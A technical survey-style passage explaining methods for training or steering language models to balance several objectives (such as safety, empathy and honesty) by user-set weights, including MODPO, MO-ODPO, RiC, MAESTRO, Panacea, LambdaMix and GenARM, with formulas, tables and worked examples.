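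| Safety difference | Weighted reward difference | Target log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.25 | −2.5 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | **3** |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| +0.4 | 0.7 | **7** |

A gap of 3 means that training has multiplied the odds of the first reply over the second by e³, or about 20. A gap of 7 means it has multiplied them by about 1,100. Ordinary DPO on the empathy labels would have a target gap of 10 in every row, whatever the safety difference. In the first row, MODPO's target favours the second reply, although most annotators would choose the first for empathy.

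A single labelled pair can't produce that reversal, because the gradient of the loss always raises the preferred reply relative to the other. The margin changes only how strongly. The gap settles at its target when opposing labels balance. If the first reply has an empathy advantage of 1, about 27% of annotators would still choose the second, and their labels push the gap back down. Most datasets have one label per pair, so this balance has to come from similar pairs with opposite labels. A model that trains long enough to memorize individual pairs can overshoot its targets.

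### When the anchor's weight is small

As the anchor's weight approaches zero, the target approaches the best policy for the remaining objectives, as the user requested. But the loss divides by that weight, so it becomes hard to train on.

Suppose the weights are 1% on empathy and 99% on safety. If the more empathetic reply in a pair scores 0.4 higher on safety, the pair's gradient with respect to the gap is about 80 times as large at the start of training as it would be with equal weights. If that reply scores 0.4 lower on safety, the gradient is practically zero. A few pairs can therefore dominate each training step while others contribute almost nothing. The loss is undefined when the empathy weight is zero.

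Zhou and colleagues avoid this in their safety tests by using a language model trained with DPO on harmlessness pairs as the margin reward model. Its log-ratios are the harmlessness rewards, and the model itself is the policy for users who put no weight on helpfulness, the anchor. In their tests on long answers, the anchor's weight never falls below 10%.

A developer with preference pairs for every objective could also anchor each run on the objective with the largest weight. With three objectives, that weight is always at least a third. Zhou and colleagues found that swapping the anchor between helpfulness and harmlessness made little difference, so changing the anchor between runs should be reasonably safe.

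### The original tests

Zhou and colleagues first tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and using six weight settings. They relabelled the pairs with two published reward models so that they could score the trained models with the same reward models.

MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF, and better than those of loss weighting or merged DPO specialists. MODPO tended to be more helpful, and RLHF slightly more harmless. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs little exploration to find refusal, an easy way to be harmless. MODPO again produced the better set of trade-offs with the original human labels, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

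"Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment" also compares MODPO with multi-objective RLHF on long-form question answering, training LLaMA-7B to balance overall preference against relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO consistently did better when the trained models were similarly far from the starting model. The relevance and factuality scorers give +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, which may have made reinforcement learning noisier. With most of the weight on factuality, the model sometimes copied passages from its source text. This avoids unsupported claims, but a user who asked for more honesty might have wanted a better answer than a copied passage.

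Training one model took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF on the safety task, and 9.4 against 34.0 on the question-answering task.

These 2023 results have some weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch and left dominated results out of their plots, so the fronts show the best checkpoints rather than what a developer would get by setting the weights and training to the end. They also scored the question-answering models with the same reward models used to train them, and did not include human evaluation in either task. Researchers have since applied MODPO to therapy-style support, alongside a simpler method called Joint-Loss DPO.

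### One run per weight vector

MODPO uses the weights in its loss but not in the policy's input. A model trained at 50% empathy therefore can't adjust to a user who wants 80%, and the developer has to train another model. Covering three objectives in steps of 10% would take 66 runs, or 264 GPU-hours at 4.0 GPU-hours each. This is less than a third of what RLHF would take, but the developer still has to store 66 sets of parameters.

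*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the time needed for separate runs with the time needed for a single model that takes the weights as input. On a web-search ranking task with five objectives, MODPO took 7.5 hours to produce 11 trade-offs, loss weighting took 4.1 hours, and the single model took 1.1 hours. MODPO also had the lowest hypervolume of the methods compared.

Their language-model test left out MODPO. On helpfulness and harmlessness with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, loss weighting took 26 hours and the single model took 2.4 hours, and their hypervolumes were almost identical (0.1687 and 0.1689). These hypervolumes measure how well the models fit held-out preference labels, which is weaker evidence than scores for the replies the models generate.

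### MO-ODPO: weights in the prompt

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) trains one model for all weight vectors and has it learn from its own replies. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, describe each training step as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector at random and round it to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights into an instruction before the user's prompt, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
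3. Have the current policy write two replies to the combined prompt.
4. Score both replies on each objective with reward models that see the original prompt but not the weights.
5. Label the reply with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and update the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.

Changing the weights can reverse the label that marks which reply is preferred. For replies A and B from the job-loss example, A would win at equal weights, and B would win with 80% of the weight on empathy. Because the prompt includes the weights, the model can learn to write more like A in the first case and more like B in the second.

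Sampling replies during training solves two problems with fixed datasets. The pairs continue to reflect the policy as it changes, whereas Gupta and colleagues note that DPO on fixed pairs overfits relatively quickly. The developer also doesn't need a dataset that labels the same replies for every objective, because reward models trained on separate datasets are enough.

A label records only which reply won, so the method loses MODPO's link between the weights and the size of the gap. A's lead of 0.034 at equal weights counts as much as B's lead of 0.410 with 80% of the weight on empathy. The higher-scoring reply also always wins, so no opposing labels limit how far the policy moves on a given pair. Training therefore no longer exactly targets the KL-penalized optimum for the weighted sum.

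Intermediate behaviour comes from different pairs reversing their preference labels at different weights. Suppose there are two objectives, and one reply scores 0.5 higher on empathy and 0.3 lower on safety than the other. It wins whenever empathy has more than 37.5% of the weight. Moving from 30% to 40% empathy reverses the label, while moving from 40% to 90% leaves it unchanged. The model can learn a gradual response if its replies produce pairs with many different thresholds.

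### MO-ODPO's results

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on two tasks: balancing helpfulness against harmlessness on HH-RLHF prompts, and balancing summary quality against factual consistency on Reddit posts. They scaled all rewards to roughly 0 to 1, gave each method roughly equal training compute, and tested each at 11 weight settings.

MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context (which reads target scores), and a reinforcement-learning model that also reads weights from the prompt. It did not fully dominate the front produced by merging specialists each trained with online DPO. Each specialist scored highest on its own objective but poorly on the other, so the merged models did worse than MO-ODPO in the middle of the range. The comparison suggests that online DPO accounts for part of MO-ODPO's advantage over Rewarded Soups, and training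 on mixed objectives for the rest.

Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 replies at weights of 80/20 and 20/80. A method won a comparison if it was better on one attribute and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the other methods'. Its advantage was smallest over the reinforcement-learning model that takes the same kind of prompt. For summaries, however, Gemini assessed conciseness instead of factual consistency, so the results provide little evidence about honesty.

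One example from Gupta and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge steering from a few replies. A user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. At 80% helpfulness, MO-ODPO's model advises against it and lists the risks, while the reinforcement-learning model suggests a fake résumé. At 80% harmlessness, both refuse. They present MO-ODPO's first reply as a good balance, and most developers would prefer it. But MO-ODPO's replies differ less between the two settings, which could mean better judgement or weaker steering.

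### How the weights are sampled

MO-ODPO's steerability depends on the weights used in training. Gupta and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that sum to 1. Its parameter α determines how even the weights tend to be. At α = 1, all weight vectors are equally likely. Lower values favour vectors with nearly all the weight on one objective, and higher values favour even splits.

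On the HH-RLHF prompts, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and a higher α made it more steerable. But on summaries, a high α made the model write nearly the same kind of summary at every weight setting. The best α was 1.0 for the HH-RLHF prompts and 0.7 for summaries.

The thresholds at which labels reverse may explain the difference. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict strongly, so the labels for many pairs may reverse near equal weights. A model trained mostly on extreme weights then gets only two sets of labels and learns two behaviours. When objectives conflict less, the same summary often wins at every moderate setting, so training that rarely includes extreme weights gives the model little signal to respond to the weights. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they showed that a developer needs to check steerability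 for each set of objectives instead of copying α from another task.

Training time also affects how much the model responds to the weights. After one epoch on summaries, its rewards were already high, but it responded only slightly to the weights. It responded considerably more after further training. A developer who stopped when the average reward looked good could end up with a capable model that barely responded to the user's weights.

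### Separate output heads for conflicting pairs

When pairs for different objectives disagree, their gradients can cancel in the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into scores for the next token. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, address this with multi-head DPO, which gives the model a separate final layer, or head, for each objective on top of one shared body. For example, empathy pairs would update only the empathy head and the shared body.

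The model applies the user's weights when it generates text. It computes each head's token scores, averages them using those weights, and converts the result into probabilities. This is equivalent to the token-by-token rule of multi-objective decoding, but the heads share nearly all the computation. With two heads on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, latency rose by 13% and memory use by 7%.

Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate ratings for each. Honesty here means admitting uncertainty, and truthfulness means factual accuracy. Reward models scored all three.

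| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| DPO on pooled pairs | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| PPO on an equal-weight sum | **0.676** | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Multi-head, all weight on helpfulness | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.224 |
| Multi-head, all weight on honesty | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| Multi-head, equal weights | 0.639 | **0.369** | **0.248** |

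At equal weights, multi-head DPO beat MODPO on all three scores. PPO scored highest on helpfulness but below the starting model on the other two.

The weights had little effect. Moving all the weight from helpfulness to honesty raised honesty by 0.005 and lowered helpfulness by the same amount, which is within the variation between runs. Equal weights gave a higher honesty score than putting all the weight on honesty. The effect is small partly because the objectives mostly agree. Helpfulness and honesty scores have a correlation of 0.715 on the evaluation set and conflict in only 24% of samples.

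Shen and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful reply was the less honest one. DPO on the pooled pairs reduced helpfulness to 0.340 and honesty to 0.073. They attribute this collapse to contradictory signals in a single head, but if the signals had only cancelled out, the model should have stayed near its starting scores, so something else probably went wrong too. The multi-head model avoided the collapse. Its helpfulness head scored 0.620 on helpfulness and 0.350 on honesty, and its honesty head scored 0.605 and 0.360. Each head did slightly better on its own objective, but a user would be unlikely to notice the difference.

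The case for multi-head DPO is therefore stronger as a way to reduce interference during training than as a way to give users control. Some conflict remains because the shared body still receives gradients from every objective, and the heads can only reweight what that body has learned.

### Preference pairs without weights

*MINT* (2026) instead selects pairs by their lowest-scoring objective, so that training doesn't reward large gains on one objective at the expense of another. In the job-loss example, the lowest scores are 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.65 for C, so C would be preferred to both. The method needs no weights, so it suits a default model better than one that users adjust.

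*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* also trains on preference pairs, but it sets minimums instead of weights. It doesn't require a numerical reward for each reply, and it achieved better trade-offs than its baselines with 1.3-billion-parameter models.

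## Training one model that takes the weights as input

A conditioned model needs only one training run for all weight vectors, because the weights are part of its input. The developer can write them into the prompt, as MO-ODPO does, or use them to set some of the model's parameters. Either way, the model has to learn how the weights should affect its responses, and some training methods teach this poorly.

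### Target scores in the prompt

SteerLM, which Yi Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes scores instead of weights. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes training an attribute prediction model on human ratings of replies, then using it to rate a larger collection of existing replies. Supervised fine-tuning on that collection teaches the language model to reproduce each reply from the prompt and the reply's ratings. A user who wants a warm reply then asks for a high rating on warmth. HelpSteer's version predicts nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4.

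*Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses this format for a baseline. It fine-tunes a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations, with a list of attributes and levels before each question.

Training of this kind teaches the model to imitate rated replies but doesn't check whether its own replies earn the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out this gap in the original method and fills it with SteerLM 2.0. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and the attribute model estimates how likely each one is to have the requested ratings. Training then moves the model toward the replies that are more likely to match. Suppose three replies would be equally common if no ratings were requested, and their chances of matching the requested ratings are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model should then write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

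Supervised fine-tuning also has no KL penalty. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own implementation of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning the text was improbable as ordinary language.

### Turning weights into targets

With SteerLM, users must work out which scores to request. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead lets them give weights, which it converts into target scores. RiC first scores every reply in a dataset with each reward model. It then rescales each reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rounds the scores to one decimal place and adds them to the prompt. The model trains on both good and bad replies, so it learns to associate replies with both high and low scores.

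The obvious conversion is linear, so that a weight of 30% becomes a target 30% of the way from the reward's minimum to its maximum. Yang and colleagues found that this works poorly, and they use a different rule for K objectives:

$$\text{target}_k=\begin{cases} r_k^{\max} & \text{if } w_k\ge 1/K\\[2pt] r_k^{\min}+K\,w_k\,(r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An objective with at least an equal share of the weight gets the maximum as its target, and the others get lower targets. The table applies both rules to the job-loss example, taking each reward's range from replies A, B and C.

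| Objective | Range | Weight | Linear target | RiC target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.60 to 0.90 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Empathy | 0.30 to 0.90 | 30% | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Honesty | 0.40 to 0.80 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Reply C scores (0.75, 0.65, 0.70), so it is as safe as the linear target and better on the other two objectives. A model that hit the linear target exactly would therefore be worse than one that always wrote C. RiC's rule instead sets targets too high for any of the three replies to reach, so the result depends on what the model does when it can't meet them.

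The rule also discards some information. Weights of (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) produce identical targets because safety and empathy both exceed a third in each case, so two users who disagree about which matters more would get the same prompt and the same behaviour. A smoother version of the rule avoids such ties and performed about equally well in Yang and colleagues' tests, but they chose the one above because it is simpler.

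Few replies in the original data score highly on several rewards at once, so RiC adds a second stage. The model writes 20,000 replies to requests for the maximum score on every objective but one and a random score on that one. The developer discards replies at or below the 70th percentile on every objective, then trains the model on the rest together with the best of the original data. With two rounds of this stage, RiC took 153 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 1,477 for five fixed-weight models.

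RiC depends heavily on the reward models that supplied its labels. When Lee and colleagues rescored its replies with harmlessness and helpfulness models not used in training, its Pareto front collapsed, while the fronts of models trained by reinforcement learning degraded much less. They attribute this to supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the behaviour of particular reward models.

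### Tying the weights to the rewards

He and colleagues also put numbers in the prompt, but the numbers are the weights themselves, and the model learns by reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), maximizes the weighted sum and adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. With K objectives, average rewards R̄ and a tolerance φ, the quantity to maximize is

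$$c_1\sum_k w_k J_k\;-\;c_2\max\!\Big(0,\;\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k(\bar R_k-w_k)^2-\varphi\Big),\qquad c_1+c_2=1$$

where J_k is the usual RLHF objective for reward k. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ change during training. In principle, each step uses the values that make the combined gradient as short as possible, a rule that either improves both terms or shows that no small step can. Calculating this exactly would be too expensive for a language model, so He and colleagues use an approximation that needs no extra gradients. They could then train a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

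The penalty addresses the abrupt switching that weighted sums can cause. In a small demonstration, a simulated fisherman earned one reward for catching fish and another for gathering wood. Agents trained on weighted sums did mostly one or the other, while a single MOC agent brought back fish and wood in roughly the proportions requested.

But the penalty can also lower a reward that the user wanted to raise. Suppose the weights are 50% safety, 30% empathy and 20% honesty, and the model averages 0.75, 0.65 and 0.70. All three averages are above their weights, so the penalty pushes all of them down, and honesty hardest. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the net push is proportional to

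| Objective | From the weighted sum | From the penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Empathy | +0.30 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Honesty | +0.20 | −0.50 | **−0.30** |

Training would then make the model less honest for a user who gave honesty a weight of 0.2, because the penalty pulls the honesty score toward 0.2. The effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the same honesty scores ran from −1 to 0, the penalty would make the model more honest.

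He and colleagues trained their model on eleven weight vectors in steps of 10%. In their tests, the order of the outcomes matched the order of the weights perfectly on both objective pairs. Performance showed no obvious decline on four random sets of weights that weren't used in training. This is a mild test of generalization, since with two objectives every weight is within 5 percentage points of one used in training.

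### Percentages in the prompt

In MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, each prompt begins with the weights in plain language, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A standard instruction then describes each objective and tells the model to favour the one with the higher weight when they conflict. The model trains with PPO on the weighted sum of rewards, so nobody has to convert weights into target scores.

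Without the description of the objectives, the model covered less of the range at the extremes. The model also seems to learn something about percentages that carries over to a new objective. Lee and colleagues trained it on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness. Its scores covered most of a front, over a range four to five times as wide as that of the starting model given the same prompts, so percentages in a prompt evidently have little effect before training.

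Even after training, the model may follow the weights only partly. Lee and colleagues found evidence of this by adjusting β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. If a model with two objectives ignored its weights, each reward would count for 50% on average, half as much as in a single-objective model, so the same β would make the penalty twice as strong relative to each reward. Reducing β to correct for this improved the fronts, which suggests that the model was still treating different weights too much alike. However, those runs also allowed more drift from the starting model before the penalty tightened, which could also explain the improvement.

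### Choosing which weights to practise

A conditioned model has to practise on many weight vectors, which the developer usually draws from a Dirichlet distribution, as in MO-ODPO. In its general form, the distribution has one positive parameter α_k per objective, and its density is

$$p(w)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{\alpha_k-1}$$

The average weight on objective k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α's. The table shows how often extreme weights occur when there are two objectives with equal α's.

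| (α₁, α₂) | Where the draws concentrate | Draws with over 90% on one objective |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Near the extremes | 41% |
| (1, 1) | Nowhere, all weights equally likely | 20% |
| (5, 5) | Near an even split | 0.2% |

Training on a fixed distribution maximizes an average, which can hide poor results for some users. If a change to the model improves the weighted sum by 0.1 for 90% of the draws and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.08, and training accepts the change. MAESTRO instead adjusts the distribution as training goes on, so that the model practises more on weights where it does badly. It starts with every α at 1 and repeats these steps:

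1. Draw a weight vector for each of eight prompts, and have the policy write a reply to each prompt under its weights.
2. Score every reply on every objective. Convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 that shows how it compares with the other seven, so that no reward dominates because of its scale.
3. Combine each reply's converted scores using its weights. Call the result R_j for reply j.
4. Shift the Dirichlet distribution toward weight vectors with a low R_j.
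5. Draw new weights for 64 prompts from the shifted distribution, have the policy write replies, and update it with PPO on the weighted sum of the original rewards.

Step 4 multiplies each α by a factor close to 1:

$$\alpha_k\;\leftarrow\;\alpha_k\,\exp\!\Big(-\eta\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\,\log w_{j,k}\Big)$$

Here R̄ is the average of the eight results, and η, which sets the step size, is 0.1 for two objectives. (Lee and colleagues' full formula has two further terms, but they cancel when R̄ is the average of the same batch.) The method also keeps each α between 0.001 and 100.

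A simple case has two draws instead of eight. The result is 0.6 at 80% safety and 20% empathy, and 0.4 at 20% safety and 80% empathy. The average in the exponent is ½ × 0.1 × (log 0.8 − log 0.2) = 0.069 for safety and −0.069 for empathy, so the safety parameter falls by 0.7% and the empathy parameter rises by the same percentage. After 100 such steps, the safety parameter would be 0.5 and the empathy parameter 2, and the average weight on empathy would have risen from 50% to 80%. If the model instead does well at both extremes and badly in between, both parameters grow and the draws gather near an even split. Lee and colleagues report that training concentrated on mixed weights rather than on a single objective.

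The weighted sum can be low even when the model has no room to improve. In the job-loss example, the best possible sum is 0.70 at equal weights and 0.82 with 80% of the weight on empathy. Even a policy that always chose the best reply would score lowest near equal weights, so those weights would keep being sampled. Measuring the gap to the best attainable score would avoid this, but finding that score requires a fixed-weight model for each weight vector. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the update in step 4 is a heuristic and doesn't exactly follow the gradient of the worst-case objective that motivates it.

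MAESTRO's ablation compares this moving distribution with the three fixed ones in the table, using HH-RLHF prompts. No fixed distribution suited both reward pairs. The (5, 5) distribution was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where its front collapsed and (0.5, 0.5) restored much of the range. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on each pair, with a modest margin on harmlessness and helpfulness and a larger one on humour and helpfulness.

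The best α for MO-ODPO also differed between tasks. The same explanation may apply here, since humour and helpfulness conflict less than harmlessness and helpfulness do. The ablation covers only three distributions on two pairs, and a developer who tuned α separately for each pair might get closer to MAESTRO. But that would take several training runs, whereas MAESTRO took one run of about 9 GPU-hours.

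### Weights as parameters

A model can overlook a line in its prompt. Panacea avoids relying on the prompt by building the weights into an adapter. An ordinary adapter adds a correction BA to each chosen matrix. Panacea writes the correction as a sum of simple pieces, each made of a column u, a row vᵀ and a number that sets its size:

$$W(w)=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}+s\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,u'_k v_k'^{\top}$$

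In Panacea, each adapted matrix has eight pieces that hold what all users share, and training sets their sizes σ_i. It also has one piece per objective, sized by the user's weight for that objective times a scaling factor s. At 50% safety, 30% empathy and 20% honesty, these pieces have sizes 0.5s, 0.3s and 0.2s. In each training step, the developer draws a random vector of objective weights, inserts it into every adapted matrix and uses the same weights to combine the training objectives. Panacea works with RLHF, DPO or supervised fine-tuning.

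The scaling factor s matters because the learned sizes σ_i usually lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would be much larger than them. The method learns a separate s for each matrix, and *Panacea* reports clearly worse fronts for every fixed value tried, from 1 down to 0.00001. Adapting only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting all of them, but adapting only the last ten worked less well, so the weights seem to need to enter before the output is largely determined.

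Each objective adds only one small piece to the adapter, and *Panacea* uses as many as ten objectives, including humour, formality, creativity and sycophancy. Across 715 weight vectors, its hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for Rewarded Soups. That test measured how well the model predicted example replies written in each style, rather than how its own replies scored. The proof that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front assumes that the adapter can represent the best policy at every weight vector, but only experiments can show whether one small piece per objective is enough for that.

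Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps several copies of parameters and combines them according to the reward weights. Unlike Rewarded Soups, which trains each specialist alone and combines their parameters afterward, CLP trains the copies together on weighted rewards, so training can correct a combination that works badly. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that takes the reward weights from the prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, this version was particularly sensitive to the distribution of the reward weights used in training.

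### LambdaMix

LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras introduced in November 2026, applies the same idea to adapters. It has one adapter per objective, and the weights mix them:

$$W(w)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,B_kA_k$$

Here r is the rank of each adapter, 8 in their experiments, and α is a fixed scaling constant, unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters. Mixing separately trained adapters uses the same formula. What differs is the training, in which the same weight vector has two roles. It mixes the adapters that write the replies, and it weights the standardized rewards that judge them:

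1. Choose a weight vector, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness.
2. Mix the adapters 70/30 and have the resulting model write eight replies to each prompt.
3. Score the replies on both objectives, standardize each reward and combine them 70/30.
4. Update both adapters to make the better replies more likely.

The helpfulness adapter therefore also learns from harmlessness scores whenever both weights are above zero. Its name describes when it is most active, and it isn't necessarily the best model for helpfulness alone.

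Xie and colleagues' two-parameter example shows why joint training can help. The even average of two separately trained specialists fell 0.9 short of the best model at equal weights. Choosing the two endpoints to maximize the total score at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) reduces that shortfall to 0.28, but leaves the endpoints 0.18 and 0.04 short of their own best scores. Joint training still produces a straight line between two models, but it can move the line closer to the good compromises.

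LambdaMix trains mostly on a few weight vectors. Its schedule starts with an even split and moves quickly toward four fixed vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw. The vector moving toward (1, 0) reaches (0.86, 0.14) after 15 of the 500 updates, and its first weight is above 0.99 after 50. The model seldom trains at (0.7, 0.3) or (0.8, 0.2), so its behaviour there depends mostly on interpolation by the mixing formula.

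Karouzos and Aletras tested whether the weight vector needs to set both the adapter mixture and the reward weights during training. One variant changed the adapter mixture but always weighted the rewards equally. Another changed the reward weights but always generated replies with an even adapter mixture. A third kept both fixed. They tested every variant at eleven mixtures. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest average score.

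| Changes during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | **0.8735** | **1.931** | **1.982** |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Fixing either the mixture or the reward weights removed more than 90% of the control. When only the mixture changes, every mixture trains toward the same even balance, so training doesn't push the adapters to differ. When only the reward weights change, the model gets no information about which weights apply, so it can only learn a compromise among them. Changing only one of the two gave a lower hypervolume than changing neither. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks. On maths problems with formatting instructions, for example, accuracy varied by 0.287 when both changed, by 0.050 when only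 the mixture changed and by 0.017 when only the reward weights changed.

The ablation doesn't show that the two sets of weights have to be identical. Bone Soups uses different weights for mixing and for rewards, and Karouzos and Aletras leave the question to future work. They also tested only two objectives at a time, so it is unknown how well three adapters for safety, empathy and honesty would mix.

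Even when the weights control average scores over a wide range, individual replies may not change sensibly. When asked about manipulative marketing techniques, LambdaMix declined at full weight on harmlessness and offered ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explained how false scarcity works and warned against it. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained misleading price comparisons but began by stressing transparency. The harmlessness scores were 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 respectively, so the reply with no weight on harmlessness scored higher than the one with equal weights.

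### Storage, prior knowledge and ignored weights

The designs differ in what they store and in what the developer has to settle before training.

| Method | How the weights enter | What it stores | What the developer must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | As target ratings in the prompt | One model | Which ratings express a user's weights |
| RiC | As target scores in the prompt | One model | Each reward's minimum and maximum |
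| MOC | As numbers in the prompt | One adapter | A reward scale on which weights make sense as targets |
| MAESTRO | As percentages in the prompt | One adapter | A description of each objective |
| Panacea | As sizes inside the adapter | One adapter with an extra piece per objective | The distribution of training weights |
| CLP | As a mixture of parameters | Several copies of parameters | The distribution of training weights |
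| LambdaMix | As a mixture of adapters | One adapter per objective | The schedule of training weights |

MAESTRO does not require a known range for any reward, but a reward with a wide range can still dominate because the policy trains on the original scores.

Storage is unlikely to determine which method to use. On Qwen3.5-9B, a prompt-conditioned adapter has 6.6 million parameters, and LambdaMix's two adapters have 13.2 million in total. Ten adapters would have 66 million, less than 1% of the model. A server can also handle many users at once by computing each adapter's output separately and mixing the outputs for each user. A prompt-conditioned model is simpler to serve because only the prompt changes between users.

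A prompt-conditioned model can ignore the weights as irrelevant text. This risk may grow as the conversation gets longer, and Lee and colleagues note that a longer prompt competes with the weights for influence over the reply. Mixed adapters affect every token, but if two adapters learn the same correction, changing the balance between them has no effect, because the weights sum to 1 and any mixture of the two equals that correction. Panacea's weights lose their effect if the scaling factor shrinks toward zero. RiC can follow its targets and still not respond to a change in the weights if the conversion rule maps the old and new weights to the same targets.

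These failures seem to be common when researchers move a method to a new setting. Karouzos and Aletras built their own versions of Panacea, MOC and prompt-conditioned CLP on Qwen3.5-9B, and none of them varied helpfulness by more than about 0.3 points across eleven weight settings. For Panacea and MOC, raising an objective's weight by 10 percentage points lowered its score in 10 of 20 steps, no better than chance. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's front stayed collapsed on Llama 2 even after four epochs. The models, training lengths and algorithms differed from the originals, so neither result shows that the original methods don't work. But a developer who adopts one of these methods should test how much the scores change with the weights before giving users a slider.

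## Steering a frozen model while it writes

Training a conditioned model changes the main model, which takes a lot of compute if the model has 70 billion parameters. The alternative is to leave the main model frozen and adjust its choice of each token as it writes. The adjustment depends on the user's weights, so the user can change them without retraining.

### Scoring the next token

Ordinary reward models are poorly suited to steering a model while it writes because they are trained to score complete responses. Choosing between "will" and "may" after the word "Things", for example, requires scoring fragments, which these reward models weren't trained on. One earlier method, ARGS, scores the fragments anyway. Another, Transfer-Q, takes ten candidate tokens, has the model write 20 more tokens after each one, and scores the results. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ARGS took 7.7 seconds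 to write 128 tokens and Transfer-Q took 130.5 seconds.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, score tokens directly with an autoregressive reward model. This is itself a language model, written π_r, and its reward for a response is the log-probability that it gives the response:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is the text before it. Each token gets its own score, and the scores add up to the reward for the whole response. Training uses ordinary preference pairs:

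$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_w\mid x)-\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This loss is the DPO loss without the starting model, and the constant β_r sets the scale. The labels cover only whole responses, but the reward model learns which tokens tend to appear in the preferred ones. After training on harmlessness pairs, it gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

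In principle, requiring the reward to be a log-probability doesn't limit which preferences it can represent. For any reward r, dividing exp(r) by its sum over all possible responses gives a probability distribution. Its logarithm differs from r only by a constant that depends on the prompt, which doesn't change the best policy.

Xu and colleagues put this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and apply it one token at a time:

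$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

The exponent 1/β is the strength of the steering. Suppose the frozen model gives "will" a probability of 0.6 and "may" 0.4, while a reward model for honesty gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At strength 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.27 for "will" and 0.73 for "may". At strength 0.5, the rule uses the square roots of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.43 and 0.57. "May" becomes more likely than "will" at any strength above about 0.29.

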